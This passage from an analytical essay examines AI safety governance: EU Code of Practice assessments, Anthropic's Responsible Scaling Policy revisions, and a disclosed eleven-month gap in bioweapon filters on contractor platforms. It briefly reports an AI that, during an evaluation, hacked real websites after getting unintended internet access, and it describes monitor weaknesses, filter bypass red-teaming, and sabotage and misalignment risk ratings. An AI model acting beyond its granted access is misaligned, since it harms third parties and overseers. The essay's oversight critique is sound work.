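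In the adequacy part, the company has to decide whether its planned safeguards suit the risk now that the new attack exists. The quarterly test is inadequate because it covers only a fixed list of methods and could not have revealed a new one. The company must also look ahead to August 2028. If it plans to release a stronger model in the winter, a missed question will be more dangerous after that, and the company may need a second safeguard, such as identity checks for users who ask detailed questions about pathogens.

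In the adherence part, the company reviews its conduct. Because this is its first assessment, the review covers the whole period since the framework took effect. If the company finds that staff skipped the June test because they were preparing another release, it must record the lapse and the reason. It also needs a remediation plan, because the same thing could happen with later releases. It might assign the test to a team that does not work on releases.

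The wording of the company's framework determines whether the weakened filter is itself a lapse. If the framework promises only to run a filter, the company adhered to it even though the filter missed 40% of the disguised questions. If it promises a filter that misses no more than 5% of them, the new result is a breach, and the company must record it. A measurable promise about performance therefore makes effectiveness part of the adherence assessment. Companies may hesitate to make such promises because they can be seen to break them.

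The company could also repair the filter within a week and conclude that its framework needs no change. The AI Office should then learn of the problem through the updated model report, but it may never see the framework assessment or hear about the missed June test.

### METR's example framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how an imaginary developer might turn these rules into a policy. METR wrote the first version in April 2025 from a draft of the Code, revised it in August to match the final text, and again in November to reflect Californian law. METR offers the document as reference material and says it does not consider the framework state of the art or sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels.

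The section on framework assessments follows Measure 1.3 almost word for word. The imaginary developer promises an assessment at least every 12 months, lists the Code's grounds for an earlier one, and describes the adequacy and adherence parts in the Code's terms. METR adds that the people responsible for risk oversight and assurance must approve framework updates, and that the developer will publish an updated version within 30 days of a material change. Requiring approval from the assurance function gives internal auditors a role that the Code does not expressly give them, but only in updates, not in assessments.

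METR's example also provides for a report that covers, among other things, questions about the risk from the next 12 months of development. Employees can comment on it anonymously and point out inaccuracies, and the developer shares it privately with its board and relevant government bodies. The example does not extend these steps to framework assessments, but a developer easily could, which would give staff who know about a skipped test a way to report it.

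When METR updated its example to match the final Code in August 2025, it removed "adequacy assessments" and red-teaming, and reduced the public transparency requirements. In its list of changes, METR attributes these and other changes to differences between the third draft and the final Code. Adequacy is still part of Measure 1.3, so the deletion probably refers to a separate or more detailed provision in the draft. The final Code also still includes red-teaming, as an example of how to evaluate a model and as a way of testing its security.

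A signatory that copied METR's assessment section would probably satisfy Measure 1.3 on paper, but its staff would not know who should do the work or what evidence to examine. A more useful clause could put the head of internal audit in charge and require that every important safeguard has been tested in the previous 60 days, on each product that relies on it, against attacks that researchers have published since the last assessment. It could also require that the results go to the board's risk committee and that safeguards be retested after every repair. The Code would allow all of this because it sets only a minimum.

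### Enforcement and the first assessments in 2026

The rules for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Enforcement began on schedule a year later (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A signatory that released a covered model on the first day of the rules would have reached its first yearly deadline on the day these powers began.

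Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which the safety chapter is meant to help them meet. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could report lapses that a company left out of its assessment.

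The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the developers.

Every signatory that placed a new covered model on the market between 2 August and early December 2025 had a first yearly assessment due by early December 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic and Google released new models that autumn, so all three have probably reached a deadline. The dates are uncertain because a product with a new name may be a continuation of an older model. Under Commission guidelines that METR quotes, everything a company develops from the same large pre-training run, the first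 and largest stage of training, belongs to one model. For models already on the market when the rules took effect, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

The European Commission page on the Code lists the signatories but gives no assessment results. Companies have no duty to publish their assessments, so the absence of results does not mean that they skipped them. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI outlined how its safety work aligns with the Code shortly before enforcement began. Such an outline can show which measures a company has adopted, but it cannot replace a dated assessment that lists the lapses and the reasons for them.

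## Anthropic's compliance reviews and policy revisions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The framework commits Anthropic to checking that it follows its own procedures. Some of the revisions came after the company, or people reading its documents closely, noticed that it might not have followed them. Each of these revisions may have improved a bad rule or relaxed a demanding one.

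### Who checks that Anthropic follows its policy

Section 4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) sets out the company's governance duties. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is in charge of implementing the policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, makes sure the work has enough resources, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives reports of violations.

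The officer therefore has a conflict of interest, because they take part in decisions and then hear complaints about them. Anthropic limits the conflict by letting staff report to other people, including at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. Reports about the officer's own conduct must include a board member among the recipients. Staff can report anonymously, and the company promises to investigate promptly and protect them from retaliation.

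Every quarter, Anthropic updates its board on reports of possible noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not". The board should therefore hear of a complaint even if investigators dismissed it, whereas many workers' concerns at Boeing went no further than a manager. When a complaint is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public. The updates depend on complaints, so the board would not learn from them about a lapse that nobody had noticed.

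Two further reviews could find such lapses. Anthropic promises to review its implementation of the policy "regularly", but does not specify an interval or a reviewer. About once a year, it must also commission an outside party to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy limits this second review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

The outside reviewer could check, for example, whether Anthropic published a Risk Report every three to six months, gave the board its quarterly updates and posted each new version of the policy by its effective date. Anthropic addresses effectiveness in its Risk Reports, which require outside review only in narrow circumstances.

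It is unclear whether the annual third-party compliance review has ever taken place. In July 2026, neither Anthropic's public log of policy changes nor its Transparency Hub, which describes its safety commitments, mentioned a completed review. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the reviews, so the company may have commissioned some and kept them private. The requirement appears to be older than the current series of policy versions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), includes it among the commitments that Anthropic kept when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

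Outside auditors have examined Anthropic's system for managing AI, and the company holds an accredited certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard in the same family as ISO 9001. The certificate is evidence that the system meets the standard, but it does not establish that Anthropic kept the promises in its own policy.

### Four lapses in the first year

Anthropic has published one detailed list of its lapses. When it replaced the first version of the policy in October 2024, it reviewed its compliance with that version and found four instances in which it had not met the "full letter" of the requirements.

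The first was a late test. Anthropic had to evaluate its models for dangerous abilities every three months, and it finished the latest round three days late. It said the delay had let its teams improve the tests. In the new policy, Anthropic clarified how to measure the interval and extended it to six months. According to the changelog, the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

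In the second case, Anthropic changed the tasks it used to test whether a model could work autonomously. The policy named placeholder tasks, and under one reading, Anthropic had to amend the text before using others. Anthropic believed the new tasks were a better test. It rewrote the ambiguous passage and said it would clarify such points earlier in future.

The third lapse mattered more for safety. To find out what a model can do, testers have to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. Some of Anthropic's tests did not use basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. A model that fails a biology test on one hurried attempt might pass after several, and a malicious user can keep trying. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and it began to track such gaps systematically.

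The fourth concerned a safety buffer. The old policy called for tests that would give early warning, with a sixfold buffer for further scaling before a model reached a dangerous level. In one area, Anthropic had no technique that could predict this buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions instead of designing tests to establish it. The new policy calls for informal estimates of how further scaling will affect a model's abilities.

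Anthropic assessed its own compliance and judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better way to track compliance. The elicitation lapse led mainly to a change in what staff did, while the other three led to changes in the policy text, two of which made the requirement less strict.

Loosening a rule can improve it, as Air Canada's lower limit for unstable approaches probably did, but the airline studied the problem first and measured the results afterwards. Anthropic's argument for the six-month interval is plausible, because a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability. The company still had to test again whenever a model's "effective compute", its training computation adjusted for better algorithms, had grown fourfold. But a three-day overrun is evidence only that the teams needed a few more days, and Anthropic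 published no comparison of the quality of rushed and unhurried tests.

The change to the buffer is harder to assess. Anthropic had good reason to remove the fixed buffer, because staff who must use a number nobody can calculate may be tempted to pretend they have calculated it. But a model can still become dangerous between two tests, which is the risk the buffer guarded against. In the same revision, Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates and doubled the maximum time between tests, and each change makes the other riskier.

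*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside critique, described the procedure for the most important decisions as little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding. It suggested strong third-party auditing as a more ambitious approach.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to stop

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level of danger by the time Anthropic had models at the current one. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. In May, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, part of a set of safeguards for models that might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that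 few employees would be capable of stealing a model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed much more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version dropped that pledge and separated what Anthropic would do by itself, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it recommended for the whole industry. For more dangerous models, the old policy had planned security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, but the new version made this a recommendation.

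The new policy also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable" and does not treat as binding.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. The first was that it could not tell clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended.

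Anthropic's second reason was that governments had acted slowly, and its third was that no company could build some of the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes its highest security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic said that defining the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily would have undermined the policy's purpose.

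The policy's main argument is about competition. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument holds only if the company that pauses is more careful than those that overtake it, and every developer has an interest in believing that about itself.

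### Critics and defenders of version 3.0

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He regards the new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments. It contains no gate that a model must pass before release. At the higher thresholds it calls for a "strong argument" that the model is safe, but Anthropic itself judges whether the argument is strong.

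Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delaying its work in two situations involving very capable models: when it has a clear lead, and when all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. Mowshowitz notes that the policy has no such commitment for the most likely situation, in which a strong competitor is close behind with weaker safeguards.

Williams and Freund reacted similarly at first but became more favourable. They point out that the old pledge had exceptions. Its first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but its second let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. They already doubted that the company would pause. A firm pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold,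 because the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. They would rather have a company that admits its constraints than one that maintains a pledge it won't honour.

Porter Airlines dealt with a similar incentive by promising not to penalize its pilots for go-arounds. That promise made it easier to take the safe action, whereas version 3.0 made it easier to report a danger and carry on.

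Anthropic's history is evidence for keeping a firm requirement. The company says its old policy forced it to develop better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and it counts this among the policy's successes. Those safeguards were a condition of releasing its models. Anthropic hopes that nonbinding public goals will create the same pressure.

One early result supports that hope. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the company's goal of finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with payment programmes that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic graded itself, but against a measurable standard that outsiders had helped to set. The result concerned how well the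 company can test a safeguard. A company will probably find it easier to meet a voluntary goal like this than one that would delay a product.

Williams and Freund suggest commitments that would have placed little burden on Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain level of ability. They also warn that other companies may copy the weaker promises but not the new reports, and that in the meantime Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

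Version 3.0 weakened the requirements for Anthropic's future models but not for its existing ones, whose safeguards stayed in place. Anthropic made the change because it expected that it could not meet the old requirements alone, not because of a lapse. Its public explanation helps outsiders judge the company, but it does not replace the protection that a binding requirement might have given.

Anthropic has since slowed down without being obliged to. In November 2026, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Many critics of version 3.0 might not have predicted steps this large. But the executives who chose to pause can also choose when to resume, and a compliance reviewer would have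 no rule to check their decision against.

### Four revisions in four months

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Several of the changes involve the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

| Version | Effective | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Defined the threshold for automated AI research more clearly; stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit | Readers had found the wording unclear |
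| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers; required regular briefings for the Trust | Listed the changes without a separate reason |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons; changed the rules on analysing individual models between Risk Reports | To match the feared threat more closely; no reason for the second change |
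| 3.4 | 8 July | Excluded one scenario from the research threshold | Discussion had exposed further problems with the definition |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Let reports describe the position up to 30 days before publication | To allow more thorough reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Required fully unredacted reports to go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular-clearance staff | Some material is highly sensitive, and the company is growing |
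| 3.4 | 8 July | Required public disclosure of redactions; let outside reviewers divide a report between them | The previous report already disclosed redactions; the second change was a clarification |

Some of these amendments made the policy stricter. Version 3.2 gave a body outside management the power to call for a review that Anthropic would not otherwise have had to commission. Version 3.3 probably brought less extreme weapons within the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, version 3.0 covered only novel weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19, while the revised text covers damage comparable to the pandemic or worse. The revised text also requires the model to be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, so the threshold may not be easier to reach overall.

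Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other. Under version 2.2, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks. On 10 February 2026 it said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one, for a model that could "compress" two years of AI progress into one.

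Anthropic removed a threshold just as its own tests were ceasing to show clearly that its models were below it. The timing looks bad, but it does not prove that Anthropic removed the threshold to avoid crossing it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy and wrote about it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had been pushing for it for about a year. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the old rule did not require one.

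Version 3.1 specified that AI progress as a whole had to double, not merely the productivity of researchers. Version 3.4 went further. If AI systems did enough research to offset a chip shortage that would otherwise have halved the pace of AI progress, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress would not have accelerated. The weakness of this reasoning is that if the shortage ended, progress might speed up abruptly at a company that already depended on AI for much of its research. Anthropic would still count the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

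A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", which activates the promises to delay and can require Anthropic to have outsiders review its Risk Report. On 2 November, Hunt's *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told TechCrunch its current models had not reached the threshold but future ones might soon. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that the company had activated part of its policy.

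### A possible lapse that outsiders noticed

Readers found a possible breach of the policy within weeks of the rewrite. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish an analysis when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. If Anthropic used such a model only internally and judged that it posed significant additional risks, it had to publish the analysis within 30 days of that judgement.

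Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect. It published its analysis 42 days later, on 7 April, when it announced the model. By then, several partner companies had been using the model for weeks. The online post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment, because it appeared to count access for some 40 further organisations as public deployment and the post finds no principled reason to exclude the earlier partners. The post considers the 30-day rule too ambiguous to determine whether Anthropic broke it, because the period starts only when Anthropic reaches its judgement and the policy sets no deadline for doing so.

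The post treats the matter as a small one for safety but a useful sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist.

Seven weeks after the announcement, version 3.3 changed the rules on these analyses. Anthropic now compares a new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For models that only its staff can use, the rule no longer covers weapons risks, only misaligned behaviour and automated research. The text still does not define public deployment, and the 30 days still start from Anthropic's own judgement. These two ambiguities had made it impossible to say for certain whether Anthropic had complied in the Mythos case, which may have prompted the revision. Anthropic has not recorded the case as a lapse in its public log.

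An annual outside review could settle such a question, but only if the reviewer could see when staff made their judgements and was free to say that the rule itself was unclear. Limiting the review to procedural compliance would not prevent this. The reviewer would still be reporting on procedure if they found that the company could never miss a deadline because it decides when the deadline period starts.

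### The separate framework for regulators

In December 2025 Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet California's SB 53 and other legal requirements. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them; and harmful manipulation. It explains how Anthropic grades its models' abilities in these areas, what safeguards it uses, how it protects model weights, and how it responds to safety incidents.

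The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and covers fewer risks than the compliance framework. Version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, and Mowshowitz objected to the removal. Anthropic still assesses all of these risks under the compliance framework, but people who read only the better-known policy will not see them.

Having two documents also leads to separate reviews. The annual third-party review in section 4 covers only the voluntary policy. Anthropic says it addresses the EU's requirements through public documents that include the compliance framework, so the yearly assessment under the EU Code of Practice would probably focus on that framework. If Anthropic broke a promise made only in the voluntary policy, for example by analyzing a new model late, the breach might therefore never reach the list of lapses that the Code requires.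 Anthropic could prevent this by having one reviewer check both documents against the same records.

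## Anthropic's Risk Reports and the filters that were not running

Anthropic's yearly outside review covers only procedure, so the company has to show in its Risk Reports that its safeguards work. It published the first in February 2026 and the second on 14 August. In the second, it disclosed a problem missed in the first, that its filters against biological weapons misuse had not run on one route to its models for eleven months.

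### How a Risk Report is made

Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The company has to describe the safeguards on each model, discuss how effective they are, estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The EU Code does not explicitly require the yearly framework assessment to discuss how effective safeguards are.

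Each report also sets a standard for the next one. Once Anthropic describes a safeguard, it must either follow that description or track noteworthy departures and report them, usually in the next Risk Report. An airline's auditors do something similar when they check last year's corrective actions. But comparing practice with the description works only if the description was accurate. If a filter has never run in some places, but staff believe it runs everywhere and write that down, they will see no departure to report.

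Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. They ask colleagues to look for gaps in the evidence and weaknesses in the method, and they usually consult trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether planned releases can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report after this approval. Both must approve it only when the decision to proceed rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

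The findings go to someone who can pay for a remedy, as they do at an airline. But the policy does not require the specialists to be independent of the safeguards they assess, whereas internal auditors in aviation should be independent of what they audit.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the report. The Trust can also request a review of any report, or part of one, whether or not it meets these conditions.

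The policy requires reviewers to have experience testing models for dangerous abilities and no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and can publish anything except confidential information. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

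Anthropic did not have to commission a review of the August report, because it had not concluded that any model crossed the threshold and the Trust had not asked for a review.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic uses contractors, recruited by outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon filters did not run on any of the contractors' traffic until April 2026, although the company had released its first models with the filters in May 2025. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, or some 400,000 a day. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

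The cause was a software setting meant only for Anthropic's internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so traffic that should have raised an alarm "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Staff who watched the filters' records would have seen no blocked messages or alerts from the contractor platforms, just as they would have if the filters had been running and no contractor had asked a dangerous question.

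In February, Anthropic listed among its safeguards the manual vetting of users it exempted from the filters. The contractors were in effect exempt, but their vendors had vetted them, not Anthropic. The company now says that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about, who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It says such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer.

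The Next Web does not report how Anthropic found the gap, but it does report that an outside tip in April 2026 alerted the company to another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. This access remained open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed off the access the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

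The response was fast, but Anthropic's own monitoring had not detected the problem. The two failures affected the same platforms, which suggests that Anthropic had given the contractors' access much less attention than its public products.

### Searching the old conversations

The filters had left no records, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts. It used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff read some of them.

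| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Staff reading that The Next Web reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | None |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30 red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they did find a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, containing information that could be used for either ordinary research or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

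The search is good evidence that contractors did not misuse the models on a large scale, but weaker evidence that no single contractor did. Red-teamers are paid to ask dangerous questions, so a malicious one would not stand out, and Anthropic had said that an attacker could probably have obtained a red-teaming job. Yet staff read only 30 of these transcripts. If those 30 came from the 378 flagged ones, a single malicious conversation among the 378 had about an 8% chance of being read. At ten minutes each, one person could have read the other 348 in about 58 hours.

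Claude Sonnet 5 may also have missed dangerous conversations, especially if users had worded their questions to look innocent. Anthropic could estimate how often this happens by hiding a few hundred known harmful conversations among the transcripts and counting how many the model misses. The Next Web doesn't mention such a check.

### How Anthropic corrected its February rating

Anthropic now says its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The specialists had assessed the filters with good methods, including rewards for outsiders who got past them and searches for publicly known ways around them. But these methods could reveal weaknesses only on routes where the filters ran.

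Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones as low, with substantial uncertainty. In August, the company said that the weapons risk from its models in February had been low, not very low. This correction must apply to known weapons, since the rating for novel weapons was already low.

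A separate change in the August report has nothing to do with the filters. In February, Anthropic had also rated the risk of sabotage by its own models as "very low but not negligible". It now rates the corresponding risk, which it calls misalignment in high-stakes settings, as low. The new rating applies to current models and does not correct the February one. Anthropic raised the rating after incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

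Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that nobody has strictly defined the difference between "very low" and "low". The correction therefore shows that Anthropic underestimated the risk, but not by how much. The company could have told readers more by publishing the share of all exchanges that the filters examined in February and the share they examine now.

Anthropic also said the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is a sensible inference, and other evidence supports it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

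### Checks that could have found the gap

The yearly review of procedures would almost certainly have missed the gap. A reviewer would have found that Anthropic published its report on schedule and that the right people approved it. A more determined reviewer might have sampled 40 exemption files to check that the company vetted everyone exempt from the filters, and might well have found a proper record in each. The contractors would presumably have had no files, because nobody had thought of them as exempt.

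A list of every route by which a person or program can send a message to a model would have been more useful. It would have covered the chat website, the interface for software developers, the tools for staff and the contractor platforms, with the filters that run on each route and the person responsible for them. Whoever filled in the entry for the contractor platforms would have had to ask whether the filters were running.

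But a route is on the list only if someone remembers it. Specialists wrote the February report, and the set of routes they evidently had in mind did not include the contractor platforms. Anthropic could check its list by comparing the number of exchanges its models handled in a day with the number the filters examined. Some of the difference would be legitimate, because some staff need to work without filters, but someone would have to explain all of it. An airline could find the turboprops missing from its flight data programme the same way, by comparing the number of flights it operated with the number of recordings it analysed.

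The most direct check is a test message. Engineers would agree on a harmless phrase that the filters always block, then send it through each route from each type of account. They would check whether the filter blocked the message and whether a record of it reached the staff who monitor misuse. On the contractor platforms, the test would have shown on the first day that neither happened. The test could run automatically every day, so that a change of settings would not go unnoticed until the next Risk Report.

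The test message would not show whether the filter catches a real question about a pathogen. Testing that requires red-teaming. The message would miss any route nobody had listed, so Anthropic would also need to compare the two counts.

Gaps in a filter's coverage matter more than its average performance would suggest. Suppose a filter runs on 99% of traffic and blocks 98% of the dangerous requests it checks. If dangerous requests were spread evenly, it would block about 97% of them. But an attacker who finds the unfiltered route will send every request that way, and the filter will block none. A company should therefore report how the filter performs on its weakest route as well as on average.

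### The red-teaming goal

On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of matching the outsiders it pays to find ways past its filters, which were still off on the contractor platforms. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, because reaching the goal was a research problem.

The comparison that Anthropic completed in October was a good test of how hard the filters are to bypass, because the outsiders had a financial incentive to find weaknesses. But Anthropic itself judged its own findings to be "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs, and that judgment is partly a matter of opinion.

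Reaching the goal could not have exposed the gap, because people can only try to defeat a filter where it is running. If Anthropic had reached the goal a year earlier, its public products would have had much stronger filters, but the contractor platforms would still have had none.

On 19 October, Anthropic removed the completed red-teaming goal from its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It still has a reason to maintain this ability, because its policy includes equally strong internal red-teaming among its plans for models that can automate AI research. The roadmap could also include a goal on coverage, such as accounting for every unfiltered exchange for 90 consecutive days, with a named owner for each exemption. The goal would not be binding, but Anthropic would have some incentive to meet it, since it accepts, as Williams and Freund note, that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. It would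 also be easier to grade than the red-teaming goal, because it depends on a count.

### What outside readers found

METR has published reviews of two sections of the Risk Reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to support it.

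Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

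The review seems to have had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR prepared a second version of its review to match the expected changes, but recommends the original as the assessment of the report it first received. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also shows that reviewers may need much more than a report's text. METR drew on material from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

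METR had less information when it reviewed the August section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight" because they based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept its conclusions. But a right of veto is incompatible with the policy's terms for a full outside review, which let reviewers publish their concerns freely. After Anthropic's October announcement about independent evaluators, METR expected different terms in future.

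A reviewer who works only from the text can find a weak argument but will struggle to notice a route the text leaves out. To find the gap, a reader of the February report would have had to ask which products the filters ran on and check the answer against Anthropic's systems.

Anthropic did give one reviewer, an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5, access to its systems to compare the draft misalignment section with internal messages, documents and the company's code. The review, which took 24 minutes, described the section as largely faithful but "more reassuring than the full record supports" in one place, and criticised Anthropic for redacting an important incident completely. Anthropic published these criticisms and accepted them as fair, but did not revise the section to address them in more detail.

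A model made by Anthropic is not an independent reviewer, as the review acknowledged, but access to the code is still valuable. Anthropic could have the same model list every place where a setting switches off a safeguard, and engineers could then check the list.

Mowshowitz had been sceptical about Risk Reports but came to value them because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The August report, for example, includes figures on how well the company monitors its own use of AI. After automated monitors flag suspicious activity, a further stage of software cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discards most of the true alarms. A company that only wanted to show it had a monitoring system would have had no reason to publish this.

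Mowshowitz was less impressed by the arguments about misalignment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents them as eight claims, including the claim that its list of threats is sufficient. Mowshowitz rejects that claim because a company that has dealt with eight dangers it thought of may still be unprepared for one it did not think of. The filter gap is an example of this problem in another part of the same report.

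Anthropic says it disclosed the failures on its contractor platforms partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

The August report and METR's later review differed on how close Anthropic was to its threshold for automated AI research, a question that affects future outside reviews. Under the policy, automation can meet the threshold by doubling the pace of AI progress, whether Anthropic has observed the doubling or only expects it. In August, Anthropic estimated that automation had less than doubled the pace.

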